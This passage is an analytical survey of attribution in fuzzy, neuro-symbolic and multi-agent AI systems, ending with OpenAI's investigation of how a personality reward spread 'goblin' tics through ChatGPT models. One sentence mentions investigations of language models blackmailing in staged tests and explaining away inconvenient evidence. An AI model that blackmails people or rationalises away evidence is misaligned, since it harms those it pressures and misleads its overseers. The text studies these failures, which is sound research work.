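Saturation makes individual inputs look irrelevant, although it seems convenient for attribution because one rule explains the whole answer. If one of the heater's 100 inputs stopped favouring "cool", the gap would fall from 30 to 29.7 and the output would barely move. The same is true of every other input, but together they decide which rule wins, so they are redundant causes, like the switches of the OR lamp.

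Cui and colleagues fix saturation by averaging the inputs' contributions to Z instead of adding them, which brings the gap in the heater back to 0.30. Transformers divide attention scores by √d for a similar reason. Across 14 datasets with 10 to 4,955 inputs, this fix and an earlier one were more accurate on average than the other TSK methods. However, the fix also makes almost every rule fire on every input, even in a system with 200 rules. Wu and colleagues list this as something that makes fuzzy systems harder to interpret, so a change that improves accuracy can also make an answer harder to explain.

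### How training changes the meaning of "cool"

The heater's designer chose what "cool" means. In an adaptive-network-based fuzzy inference system (ANFIS), a training algorithm chooses. ANFIS arranges a TSK system as a network with five layers, which

1. calculate the membership degrees;
2. multiply them to get each rule's firing strength;
3. normalise the firing strengths;
4. multiply each normalised weight by the rule's conclusion;
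5. add up the results.

Training usually alternates between two steps. The algorithm first holds the membership functions fixed and finds the conclusions that best fit the data. It then holds the conclusions fixed and adjusts the membership functions' centres and widths by gradient descent, in small steps that reduce the error.

This procedure does not keep "cool" near temperatures that people would call cool. In an extreme example, the centre of "cool" moves to 21 °C and that of "hot" to 23 °C, and both widths increase to 9. A room at 22 °C is then both cool and hot to degree 0.99. If the conclusions become 882% of full power for "cool" and −782% for "hot", the output at 22 °C is 50%, and between 20 and 24 °C it stays within four percentage points of the original heater's. The arithmetic is as easy to trace as before, but the rule "if the room is cool, run the heater at 882%" does not explain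 the heater's behaviour.

Real training can produce a milder version of this overlap. Khaled, Kaymak and Genga (2026), in *Alternating Bi-Objective Optimization for Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems*, scaled all inputs to run from 0 to 1 and measured how far apart neighbouring fuzzy sets were:

distinguishability = √( (difference in centres)² + (difference in widths)² )

Researchers have typically wanted scores above about 0.4. Ordinary ANFIS models with five rules scored between 0.08 and 0.16 on nine public datasets, so many of their labels would have been hard to tell apart.

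### Is interpretability a myth?

*From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems* (Hüllermeier, 2017) argues that the interpretability of fuzzy models learned from data is a myth. It begins with a case where rules work well, in which an expert on dyeing polyester used eight rules to describe how the colour depends on temperature, time and dye concentration. One rule was "if temperature is high and concentration is high, then colour yield is very high". The expert knew what each term meant before anyone turned it into mathematics.

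When a fuzzy system is learned from data, its fuzzy sets depend on a random sample and sometimes on a few outliers, and the algorithm tunes them for accuracy, so there may be no suitable word for them. Showing users the exact membership functions could overwhelm them with detail, while showing only words assumes that the words fit. Accurate models also tend to need many rules, which interact. The person reading the model did not write its rules, and so can no longer rely on knowing what the rules were meant to express.

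Hüllermeier also objects to the flat structure of rule bases. Each rule covers a small region of the possible inputs, so describing a complicated relationship takes many rules. If each input has three labels and the rules cover every combination, three inputs need 27 rules and ten need 59,049. Grouping similar data can reduce the number of rules, but those that remain still have a condition for every input.

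Hüllermeier offers an argument rather than an experiment, and acknowledges that interpretability is difficult to measure objectively. The claim that learned fuzzy models are no more interpretable than any other kind, and often less, is probably too strong for a model with five rules and four inputs. But it seems right that anyone who calls a learned rule base readable should have to show that it is.

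Khaled and colleagues respond by training for accuracy and readability together. After each ordinary training step, their method, X-ANFIS, takes a separate step that moves the centres of neighbouring fuzzy sets to bring their distinguishability closer to a target of 0.5. Distinguishability reached 0.50 on all nine datasets. The method's R², the share of variation a model explains, stayed within 0.02 of ordinary ANFIS on seven of them. It was 0.03 higher on the eighth, but fell from 0.56 to 0.43 on the ninth, a dataset of aircraft-wing noise.

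These results show that accurate fuzzy models don't always need heavily overlapping sets, at least with five rules. They are weaker evidence that the labels are meaningful. Five centres between 0 and 1 can be at most 0.25 apart on average, so a mean score of 0.5 must come partly from differences in width. A narrow set in the middle of a wide one can score well even when there is no good reason to give it a separate label. Khaled and colleagues did not test whether people could understand the rules, and they report that with 50 rules they had to either leave some inputs uncovered or give up coherent labels.

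Yong, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *KANFIS*, avoid the explosion of rules by adding membership degrees instead of multiplying them, so the number of rules grows in proportion to the number of inputs. They trained the system to predict a power plant's output and compared its six most important rules with engineering textbooks. One rule lowers the prediction when the air temperature is high, which matches the known physics, since hot air is less dense, so less of it flows through the turbine.

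Another of the six rules shows that an "and" can be as misleading as a label. It applies if the exhaust vacuum is low, the air pressure is medium and the humidity is high, and it contributes

0.307 × (2.96 × low vacuum + 0.14 × medium pressure + 0.16 × high humidity)

If the vacuum is fully "low" and the other two conditions completely fail, the rule still contributes 91% of its maximum, whereas it would contribute nothing if the conditions were multiplied. The formula is perfectly traceable, but the rule depends mostly on vacuum, and someone who read only its wording would think all three conditions had to hold.

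The size of a rule base strongly affects whether a person can follow all of it. In *Human-Readable Neuro-Fuzzy Networks from Frequent Yet Discernible Patterns in Reward-Based Environments*, Hostetter, Saha and colleagues (2025) built fuzzy systems that choose the next exercise for students of probability, using 142 measurements of each student's work. An earlier version had about 270 rules with 142 conditions each. Their new method keeps only conditions that apply often and are not shared by too many rules, which reduced the average to 9.7 per rule. One sample rule applies to a student who has had few hints, whose performance is average and who often answers questions about De Morgan's law correctly.

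That rule is easy to read, but the system has about 287 rules with roughly 2,800 conditions in total, too many for anyone to keep in mind while working out how the rules combine. In a trial that analyzed results from 173 students, those who used the simplified system learned about as much as those who used a neural network or two other rule-based systems, and finished around 40 minutes sooner. The trial did not test whether anyone could predict the system's choices from its rules.

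### AND and AND-NOT in a language model

Some hybrid systems use fuzzy rules to steer a language model from outside. Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, instead put fuzzy operations inside a transformer with 125 million parameters and 12 layers, about the size of GPT-2 small. In June 2026 Oskin reported replacing a quarter of each feed-forward layer, by parameters, with pairs of fuzzy units. Each pair calculates two numbers between 0 and 1, A and B, from the current token's vector, and outputs

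A AND B = A × B

A AND NOT B = A × (1 − B)

If A is 0.9 and B is 0.2, the outputs are 0.18 and 0.72. Training determines what A and B detect, so the design guarantees which operation is applied to them but not that their labels are accurate.

The fuzzy units reduced general performance only slightly. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and a perplexity of 19 is like choosing among 19 equally likely tokens. After one pass through the training data, the fuzzy model had a perplexity of 19.11, compared with 19.00 for an ordinary model of the same size. After a second pass, the figures were 18.36 and 18.32.

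The fuzzy model's losses were larger on grammar. On a test of whether models prefer a correct sentence to an incorrect one, the fuzzy model scored 79.0% after the second pass and the ordinary model 82.3%. Some of its largest losses were on words such as "any" and "ever", which usually need a negative or a question nearby, so the built-in NOT evidently did not help the model with negation in language. All these results come from one training run per model, so small differences may not be reliable.

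### Where the logic survived

A fuzzy unit can easily stop performing logic. If B settles at 0.5 for every token, A AND B and A AND NOT B both equal half of A, so the unit detects only A. Oskin found that this had happened almost everywhere except in the first layer.

The average of A × B was 0.134 in the first layer and between 0.013 and 0.040 in the later layers reported. This drop is weak evidence by itself, because A was also much smaller in the later layers, which alone would account for most of it. Checking whether B still varies when A is high is more informative. In the first layer, 36 of 257 active units passed a low threshold for this, and in the seventh layer none of the five active units did. By a stricter standard, fewer than ten units in the whole model clearly used both A and B.

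Oskin also trained small networks with the same units to decide whether a string of bits contained an odd or even number of 1s, a task that rewards multiplication. In 15 runs, the share of units using both A and B jumped from 0.6% to 47.5% when the network learned the task. The units can therefore learn logic, but training does not always lead them to use it. The language model probably lost it because predicting the next word rarely requires it.

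### Removing readable units

One of the clearest units in the first layer distinguishes frequent tokens such as "the" and commas from content words such as "Nintendo". Oskin removed the unit's output to test whether the model depended on it. The loss changed by less than 0.001, which is negligible.

Other units could have been carrying the same information, so Oskin removed the direction in the first layer's output that represents the distinction, which blocks every unit that writes to it. This did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of the same size. For a unit that detects sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228.

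The model uses these features but doesn't depend on the particular units that make them readable. When such a unit fires, that is good evidence that the feature is present but little evidence that the unit caused the next word. Researchers can also remove a direction from an ordinary transformer, so the result is more informative about the features than about the advantages of fuzzy logic.

Tests on whole blocks of fuzzy units showed redundancy too. Removing the first layer's fuzzy units raised perplexity by about 187, while removing those of any one later layer raised it by only 1 to 6. Removing the fuzzy units from all 12 layers at once raised the loss by 5.16, more than the total of about 3.5 from removing them one layer at a time, as we would expect if the layers partly compensate for one another. But removing the same number of ordinary units from every layer raised the loss by 4.63,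 so a large part of the effect is not specific to fuzzy units.

### Units with a short memory

AND and AND-NOT only combine information at the current token, although grammar often depends on earlier words. Oskin added units that remember whether something occurred recently:

memory now = the larger of (membership now) and (γ × previous memory)

With γ near 1, a unit retains information almost indefinitely. Oskin started γ at about 0.99, but training reduced it until the typical half-life of a unit's memory was about 1.5 tokens. The best version scored 81.0% on the grammar test after each pass. This closed the gap with the ordinary model after the first pass, but only part of it after the second.

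Several of these units are easy to label. One responds to words such as "rather", "more" and "less" and makes "than" more likely soon after. Its average membership is 0.55 to 0.64 on "more" and "less" but only 0.05 on "than", so labelling it by the word it promotes would misdescribe when it fires. The evidence for these detectors is where they fire and what they promote. It would be stronger if removing this unit, for example, made the model omit "than".

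Oskin estimates that people could name at least about 2% of the parameters in a model with these units. A model with half its feed-forward budget in fuzzy units finished training with a perplexity of 21.6, but every model with a larger share eventually broke down, after about 136,000 steps at 75% and about 16,000 at 100%. The likely cause is that the fuzzy memberships get stuck near 0 or 1, where gradients almost vanish, but Oskin has not confirmed this.

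### Fuzzy attention

A month later, *Legible-by-Construction* (Oskin, 2026) extended the approach to attention. The simplest version limits each number in an attention head's value vector to between 0 and 1, so that it can act as a detector. Another version combines pairs of detectors with AND and AND-NOT. Both versions leave each detector's effect on the output to be learned in training. An earlier attempt to tie the heads' outputs directly to words had failed because the detectors stopped responding to context.

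Oskin counted a detector as selective if it varied with context and was close to 0 or 1 on more than half of all tokens. In the paper's main result, 44% to 62% of detectors were selective across five designs. A selective detector need not have a clear meaning, and only about half of the examples Oskin looked at could be given a clear label. One responded to words such as "body", "mind" and "love", and another to "regardless", "going", "the" and "not".

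Training penalties meant to make detectors tidy can also be too strong. One penalty pushed detectors towards 0, and another pushed them towards 0 or 1, whichever was closer. For the AND designs, using both penalties left the detectors strongly on less than 1% of the time, and many outputs became constant, so they looked perfectly crisp but carried no information about the input.

Oskin then combined fuzzy attention with the fuzzy feed-forward units, including those with a short memory. In the combined models, only 30% to 35% of the attention outputs were selective, and the outputs in the early layers were mostly constant. Oskin suggests that the feed-forward units had taken over the simpler work. Ordinary units still made up between half and three quarters of the feed-forward budget, so these models are not fully readable.

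Oskin describes these models' quality as equal to an ordinary model's. That is fair after one pass through the data but slightly overstated after two. After the second pass, the ordinary model correctly predicted the last word of a passage 27.5% of the time, compared with about 26% for the two most readable models. Their perplexity on that test was 98.2 and 94.6, compared with 78.1 for the ordinary model (lower is better). Each model had only one run, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to chance.

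In the paper's main example, the model completes the prompt "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst" at a probability of 83%. Because components add their results to a shared total, Oskin could split the score for "worst" among them. Three quarters of the score came from attention heads and named feed-forward units. A unit that promotes superlatives such as "greatest" and "least" made one large contribution, and a unit that promotes "not" and "instead" made another.

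Oskin summarises this as superlative AND negation giving "worst", but the two contributions are added, not combined by a logical AND. The superlative unit does perform a logical operation: it fires when one detector of words like "the" is on and another such detector is off. This operation is part of the design, whereas an attribution graph would have to reconstruct it after training. Knowing the operation still doesn't explain why it should produce superlatives, and Oskin does not claim to know why.

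The sentence opens a famous novel, so the model may have memorised it. Splitting the score cannot distinguish a memorised answer from one that the model composed, and it omits effects that pass through later components. Oskin leaves editing the named units to future work. Switching off the superlative and negation units, in this sentence and in ones the model has never seen, would show whether the model needs them to produce "worst" or whether other units would raise the score enough without them.

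## Tests of systems made of several interacting parts

Oskin's models mix fuzzy and ordinary units inside a single network. Other hybrid systems keep their parts separate, and developers can record what each part passes to the next at the interface between them. But the recorded values may not mean what their names suggest, and a fault may have more than one source.

### Fuzzy logic applied to human labels

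FLAIR, presented at the ACL conference in 2026, uses fuzzy rules to steer a language model's mathematical reasoning. Reinforcement learning tunes the rules with feedback on whole solutions. A rule's firing strength should be easy to record, but a score for the whole solution can't show whether the rule helped or merely fired on the way to a correct answer. To find out, a researcher would have to switch off that rule and run the system on the same problems again.

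Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FGD-Align*, apply fuzzy logic to the human labels instead. Their system handles a comparison between answers A and B in five steps:

1. Each annotator compares the answers on criteria such as helpfulness and truthfulness, and the system turns each verdict into a triangular fuzzy number, which has a lower bound, a core value and an upper bound. "A is slightly better" becomes (0.6, 0.7, 0.8), and a tie becomes (0.4, 0.5, 0.6).
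2. For each criterion, the system estimates a consensus, ranks the annotators by how close they are to it and takes a weighted average of their numbers.
3. It combines the criteria, giving more weight to those on which the annotators agree.
4. It averages the three values of the result to get one number, the consensus strength μ.
5. The language model trains on the comparison, with μ as the target.

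The last step is a version of direct preference optimisation. With the margin defined as before, the loss is

loss = −μ × log σ(margin) − (1 − μ) × log σ(−margin)

which pushes the model towards A with a force of μ − σ(margin). If μ is 0.6, the force starts at 0.1 and disappears once σ(margin) reaches 60%. In ordinary direct preference optimisation it starts at 0.5 and never quite disappears. A contested comparison therefore has much less effect on the model than a clear one.

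Anyone with the labels can recompute everything up to μ. With the published formula and settings, three annotators get weights of about 0.15, 0.68 and 0.15, from closest to the consensus to furthest, so, surprisingly, the annotator who agrees most with the group counts no more than the one who agrees least.

The second is that the fuzziness seems to cancel out. The bounds of every label lie exactly 0.1 either side of its core value, and any weighted average keeps this symmetry, so step 4 returns the averaged core value. Replacing (0.6, 0.7, 0.8) with 0.7 should therefore leave μ unchanged. Yet Pan and colleagues report an accuracy of 90.0% with fuzzy numbers and 85.5% with single values, a difference of nine answers in a test of 200 comparisons. Unless the software departs from the published formulas, something other than fuzziness must explain the difference, such as chance variation in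 training.

Their experiments on larger parts of the system are more convincing. On a dataset labelled by four language models, ordinary direct preference optimisation with majority voting was 78.5% accurate. Replacing the majority vote with the new way of combining labels raised accuracy to 85.5%, and then replacing the loss raised it to 90.0%. Each step changed only one part, so this is reasonable evidence that both changes help.

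None of these experiments retrains the model with one label or annotator removed. So although a developer can calculate how one person's verdict changed μ, they can't calculate how it changed what the model later wrote.

The evidence that the method preserves minority preferences is also indirect. On prompts where annotators had disagreed, the trained model gave more varied answers than one trained with ordinary direct preference optimisation, but varied answers need not include what the minority wanted. Pan and colleagues also scored how close the model's preferences stayed to 50% on contested comparisons, with 1 as a perfect score. Their model scored 0.921, but the model they started from already scored 0.920.

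### Right action, wrong reason

Hybrid systems that process images often combine a neural network that recognises concepts with rules that turn those concepts into a decision. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) describe a simplified driving system with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and otherwise go". Developers usually train such systems only on the correct action, because labelling every concept in every image is expensive. The network therefore has to learn what "pedestrian" and "red light" refer to from the correct actions alone.

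Suppose it learns them the wrong way round:

| Scene | Correct reading | Swapped reading | Action in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | neither | neither | go |
| Pedestrian only | pedestrian | red light | stop |
| Red light only | red light | pedestrian | stop |
| Both | both | both | stop |

The swapped system acts correctly in every scene, so no number of examples of this kind could expose the mistake. Researchers call it a reasoning shortcut when a system gets the right answers and follows its rules, but its concepts have the wrong meanings.

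A swap is only one possibility. Three of the four scenes require stopping, and three combinations of concepts lead to "stop". The network could assign any of those combinations to each of the three scenes, so 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 readings always produce the right action, but only one of them is correct.

To state the condition in general, let f(x) be the concepts that the network reports for an image x, f\*(x) the true concepts and β the rules. Training on actions alone can do no better than

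β(f(x)) = β(f\*(x)) for essentially every image x in the data

The correct reading, f = f\*, satisfies this equation. But as with the rival circuits for XOR, other readings satisfy it too if the rules give the same action for two different combinations of concepts and the data include that action. Marconato and colleagues show that this remains true with unlimited, error-free data and correct rules, provided the network is flexible enough to learn the alternatives.

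The problem remains with fuzzy logic. Logic Tensor Networks, one of the designs that Marconato and colleagues review, use it to turn rules into formulas that a network can train on. A common fuzzy version of "a or b" is a + b − ab, the same formula as for the OR lamp. If "red light" is true to degree 0.9 and "pedestrian" to degree 0.2, "stop" is true to degree 0.92, and swapping the two degrees gives the same result. Fuzzy logic also adds a difficulty, because logically equivalent rules can become different formulas. "Pedestrian" and "pedestrian and pedestrian" mean the same thing, but if "and" is multiplication, a degree of 0.5 for the first becomes 0.25 for the second.

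The swapped system's explanation is exact for only one of its two steps, which is a problem for attribution. When the system stops for a pedestrian, its record correctly shows that the "red light" concept triggered the rule. A reader would conclude that the car had seen a red light when there was none. The error is in the step from image to concept, and it can't be found by examining the rules.

Changing the rules can reveal that a concept network has swapped two concepts. Marconato and colleagues imagine moving a network that confuses pedestrians with red lights into an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. The ambulance would then drive on when there is a pedestrian in the road. A safer test would be to erase the pedestrian from an image and see which concept changes. This counterfactual test at the interface works only if somebody knows what the image contains.

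### When the rules allow only one reading

Before training a system, developers can check whether its rules allow more than one reading. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat this as a puzzle. In their simplest example, a network sees pictures of the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3 and has to give each one a different label. It is told only that

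- the labels for the pictures of 0 and 3 add up to 3;
- the labels for the pictures of 1 and 2 add up to 3.

The first pair can be labelled 0 and 3, 3 and 0, 1 and 2, or 2 and 1. The second pair gets the remaining two labels in either order, so there are 4 × 2 = 8 possible labellings. Giving the network the correct label for the picture of 1 leaves two, because 0 and 3 could still be swapped. A second label, for the picture of 0 or 3, leaves only the correct one.

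Takemura and colleagues prove that a unique one-to-one reading is possible only if no two concepts can change places, but they also give an example where this condition isn't sufficient. Suppose three symbols stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require the second to be one more than the first and the third to be one more than the second, counting 0 as one more than 2. Exchanging any two labels breaks a rule. But the readings 0-1-2, 1-2-0 and 2-0-1 all obey the rules, so a check that only exchanges pairs doesn't detect that every label can move round by one place.

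They also prove that deciding whether a set of rules has a unique reading is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast for every set of rules. In practice, their searches on eight benchmarks took about half a second or less, although they stopped counting at 10,000 shortcuts. They then tried to remove the shortcuts with a repair algorithm. It repeatedly finds a wrong reading, picks a concept on which that reading is wrong, and fixes the concept's meaning.

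| Benchmark | Concept outputs | Shortcuts | Shortcuts if each concept is used once | Outputs fixed by the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR (digits) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half (digits) | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd (digits) | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| MNIST-Math (digits) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Kandinsky (shapes) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR (objects) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 | repair failed |
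| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 |
| SDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | repair failed |

Takemura and colleagues count six of the eight repairs as successes, which is accurate but generous. On BDD-OIA the algorithm had to fix all 21 outputs, and on Kandinsky all eight. Specifying the meaning of every concept saves no work over labelling the concepts in the first place, so the method saved work only on the digit tasks.

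The two failures are puzzling because each step of the published algorithm fixes an output that it hadn't fixed before. It should therefore finish within 21 steps on SDD-OIA and eight on CLE4EVR, well below the limit of 100. Takemura and colleagues suggest that fixing one output at a time removes too few readings, and they cite their proof that finding the fewest outputs to fix is computationally hard. But the algorithm can succeed without finding the fewest, since fixing all of them must always work. The failures probably come from how they encoded these two tasks.

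The counts for the driving and shape tasks may also be higher than they would be with real training data, because Takemura and colleagues used only two to eight artificial examples per task. More examples could rule out many of the readings, but not the swap of pedestrians and red lights under the simple driving rule, which fits every possible example.

### Learning the rules as well

Some systems learn both their concepts and their rules from data, which gives them more ways to go wrong. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-Based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of deciding whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd or even. The training pairs are even-even, odd-odd and odd-even, but never even-odd.

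A system could learn to recognise only whether each digit is odd (1) or even (0), and then subtract the second number from the first:

| Pair | Learned calculation | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Even, even | 0 − 0 = 0 | even (0) |
| Odd, odd | 1 − 1 = 0 | even (0) |
| Odd, even | 1 − 0 = 1 | odd (1) |
| Even, odd (not in training) | 0 − 1 = −1 | odd (1) |

The system answers all the training pairs correctly but fails whenever an even digit comes before an odd one. Both its concepts and its rule differ from the intended ones, so inspecting either alone might not show why it fails.

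Bortolotti and colleagues don't require the learned concepts to have the original names or order, because nobody gave the system any names. They accept a system if each learned concept corresponds to exactly one true concept, possibly with its values renamed, and the learned rule compensates for these changes. For example, if a system labels every odd digit "even" and every even digit "odd", its rule must treat "even" as odd and "odd" as even.

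They then count the shortcuts, which are combinations of concepts and rules that fit the training data without meeting this standard. Takemura and colleagues summarise the result: if there are no shortcuts among systems that are always certain of their concepts, there are none among uncertain systems either, and the data determine both the concepts and the rule. This guarantee is useful because it reduces an infinite set of possible systems to a finite one. But in the experiments by Bortolotti and colleagues, existing methods often failed to meet the condition, even with several remedies at once.

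### Remedies for reasoning shortcuts

The obvious remedy is to label the concepts directly, but this is expensive. Another is to train the system on several tasks that share the same concepts. For example, the driving system could also be trained on the ambulance's rule, which in an emergency requires going at a red light but stopping for a pedestrian. A network that had swapped the red-light and pedestrian concepts would then make mistakes that training would have to correct.

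Marconato and colleagues say that such remedies can greatly reduce shortcuts or even remove them when the rules are fixed in advance. They add that finding an effective remedy without expensive labelling is still an open problem. Both statements fit the repair results, where a few labels were enough for simple arithmetic but not for driving.

A more modest aim is for the system to represent its own uncertainty. If the data can't distinguish a pedestrian from a red light, the system should give each a probability of 50%. But many systems treat the probabilities of different concepts as independent, and Takemura and colleagues cite earlier research showing that this prevents them from expressing such uncertainty correctly. Under the driving rule, two independent probabilities of 50% leave a 25% chance that neither is present, so the system would stop with a probability of only 75%. Training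 penalises this, and the system can reach 100% only by giving at least one concept a probability of 100%, even if it is the wrong one.

Reasoning shortcuts matter less if the system only has to choose the right action under the same rules, but they matter a great deal if someone wants to use its concepts as an explanation, move them to another task or prove that the car always stops for pedestrians. Such a proof could be valid for the concept named "pedestrian" even if that concept actually represents red lights.

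### Several language models, one failure

The parts of a multi-agent system are usually language models with separate instructions, such as one that searches the web, one that calculates and one that checks the result. The messages they exchange are in ordinary language, so they are much easier to read than a transformer's internal activity. When the system fails, a developer can read the log to find out which agent caused the failure and at which step.

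Researchers score methods for tracing a failure to an agent and a step in two ways. Agent-level accuracy is the proportion of failed runs in which a method identifies the same agent as a reference label. Step-level accuracy is the proportion in which it identifies the same step. Identifying the step is harder because a run may have only three agents but dozens of steps.

The Who&When benchmark (2025) contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which human annotators labeled the agent and step responsible for each failure. The highest accuracies were 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step. Language models have improved a lot since then, so these figures are a poor guide to what current models could do. The benchmark's definition of a decisive error is of more lasting interest. A step is decisive if replacing it with a correct one would have turned the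 failure into a success, and if several steps qualify, the earliest is treated as the decisive error.

This is the counterfactual definition of a cause with a tie-breaking rule added. The rule matters because correcting any one of several steps may fix the same error. Suppose a hotel costs £90 a night, but the search agent reports £80. The calculating agent multiplies this by three nights and gets £240. The checking agent should reopen the hotel's page but approves the bill without doing so. Either a correct report from the search agent or a proper check would have produced the right answer, £270.

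The failure required both mistakes, so they are joint causes, like the switches of the AND lamp. Who&When would attribute the failure to the search agent because its mistake came first. A developer might sensibly prefer to repair the checking agent, which could also catch other agents' mistakes. This disagreement is about how to assign responsibility, not about what happened, so the log can't show which agent is "really" to blame.

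Mistakes can also cancel out. If the calculating agent had wrongly added a £30 fee, the bill would have come to £270, the correct amount. An investigator who looked only at failed runs would miss both mistakes, and one who tested the search agent by correcting only its report would make the result worse, because the bill would rise to £300.

Long runs often contain more than one mistake. If each of 20 steps has an independent 5% chance of going wrong, about 36% of runs (0.95²⁰) will have no mistakes, and about 41% of the rest will have at least two. Real mistakes are not independent, since an agent that receives a wrong price is likely to produce a wrong bill. This makes it even harder to separate an agent's own mistakes from those it inherited.

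The reference labels have a related weakness. To label a step as decisive, an annotator who has only the log must imagine how the rest of the run would have gone if that step had been correct. For example, the annotator must judge whether the checking agent would have accepted the right price or found something else to change. Two careful people can answer differently, so a method that disagrees with the label is not always wrong. High accuracy would show that a method reproduces human judgements about causes, which is useful, but would not establish that it finds the actual causes.

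### Replacing one message and running the system again

A developer who has saved every message and the state of every agent doesn't need to imagine the rest of the run, because they can go back to the suspect step, replace one message and let the system continue. This is activation patching applied to messages instead of internal activity. Pan and colleagues followed the same logic when they replaced one part of their training procedure, but each of their experiments required retraining a model, which rerunning a set of agents does not.

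A single rerun proves little, because language models generate text partly at random. A system that failed once might succeed three times out of ten if the developer restarted it from the same step without changing anything. A fair test therefore compares many reruns with the replacement to many without it. If the system succeeds in eight out of ten runs with the correct price and three out of ten with the original message, the estimated effect is 50 percentage points, though with so few runs the estimate is very uncertain.

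The choice of replacement matters as much here as it does inside a transformer. Replacing the last message with the correct answer will always turn a failure into a success, but this doesn't show that the last agent caused the failure. A fair replacement uses only information that the agent had or could have obtained. For the search agent, it could use the price on the page but not the final bill.

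Developers can also test their methods by planting a mistake. They can take a successful run, change the £90 in one message to £80 and restart the system from that point. If it now fails much more often than in unaltered reruns, they know that the change was responsible, without relying on an annotator's opinion. However, planted mistakes may be easier to spot than the ones agents make themselves.

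Some runs can't be repeated exactly because a web page may have changed since the original run, or an agent may already have sent an email or made a payment. Developers can replay recorded responses instead of contacting external services, but this works only while the agents make the same requests as before. If a corrected message leads an agent to open a page that no agent opened in the original run, the recording won't contain a response.

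## Investigations of unexpected behaviour in commercial models

Retraining a commercial model takes much more compute than rerunning a set of agents from a saved message, so when a released model behaves oddly, its developer tends to start from records of the original training, such as rewards, rollouts and saved copies of the model. Between April and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published several investigations of this kind into metaphors about goblins, replies in the wrong language, blackmail in staged tests, and reasoning that explained away inconvenient evidence.

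### The goblins

OpenAI first measured ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar and researchers checked for verbal tics. Since the model's launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and that of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time it was concentrated in responses that used the optional "Nerdy" personality, which added instructions to the prompt. These made up 2.5% of responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so a Nerdy response had on average about 78 times as many mentions as a response without it.

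OpenAI set aside the explanation that the model was reflecting an internet trend for goblins, because such a trend would have affected all the personalities more evenly. The Nerdy personality's instructions were a more plausible alternative, because they told the model to be playful and to enjoy the world's strangeness. They could have led to some mentions of goblins even if training had not encouraged them, and OpenAI accepts that they explain part of the behaviour.

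To check whether training contributed, OpenAI compared rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other rollouts for the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the rollouts with those words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked. If the words had made no difference, we would expect about 50%. OpenAI does not report how much higher the scores were.

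An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, so the extra reward may have been for the rest of the answer. BehaviorTrace dealt with a similar problem by controlling for fluency. OpenAI could have checked this without retraining by replacing "goblin" with a duller word and scoring the answer again, but it reports no such test. The distinction hardly matters for explaining how the habit grew, since reinforcement learning makes every word of a high-scoring answer more likely, but it does matter for fixing the problem, because a reward for playfulness in general could encourage another habit after the model stopped mentioning goblins.

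### How the goblins spread

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were in the prompt, yet mentions of goblins also appeared without them. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from one setting to the other. The parallel rise fits that account, but it would also fit a separate cause that made creature words more common everywhere.

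OpenAI also describes a feedback loop through the training data. The reward makes playful answers more common, some of those answers contain the word "goblin", and developers then reuse the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. The next model learns the word directly from these examples, whatever the prompt. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Further checks identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics too, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

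An experiment on small open models gives some independent support to this part of the account. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on answers that mentioned goblins, always with the same instructions in the prompt. One set of instructions was the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. When the researchers trained only with persona instructions of this kind, the models mentioned goblins in 63.8% of answers with those instructions and 0.4% of answers with other instructions.

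The result changed when the models had first trained on goblin answers with no added instructions:

| Training | Goblins with the persona instructions | Goblins with other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Without instructions only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With persona instructions only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| First without, then with | 72.8% | 68.0% |

The 68.0% overstates the spread, since the first stage alone had produced 46.4%. The second stage still added about 22 percentage points in settings where it had previously added almost nothing, which suggests that reusing outputs is an important step. Once a model mentions goblins without the Nerdy prompt, further training with the prompt may strengthen the habit everywhere. But Zhao and colleagues taught the word by example, whereas OpenAI's models learned it through reinforcement learning, which may generalise differently.

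OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. This confirms that the personality's instructions contributed to the mentions, but it is little evidence about the reward's effect, because the model's weights had not changed. GPT-5.5 never launched with the personality and still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, so the increase could have come from the reused answers, the reward itself or both. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction not to mention goblins to its coding product, Codex.

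For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out examples with creature words. Making both changes is a sensible way to get rid of the goblins, but if they disappeared, it would not be clear which change had worked. Four training runs, one for each combination of the two changes, would separate their effects. OpenAI does not report a run with only the reward removed. Its explanation is very plausible and more specific than most, but nobody outside the company can say how many of the goblins the reward accounts for.

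### Replies in Russian

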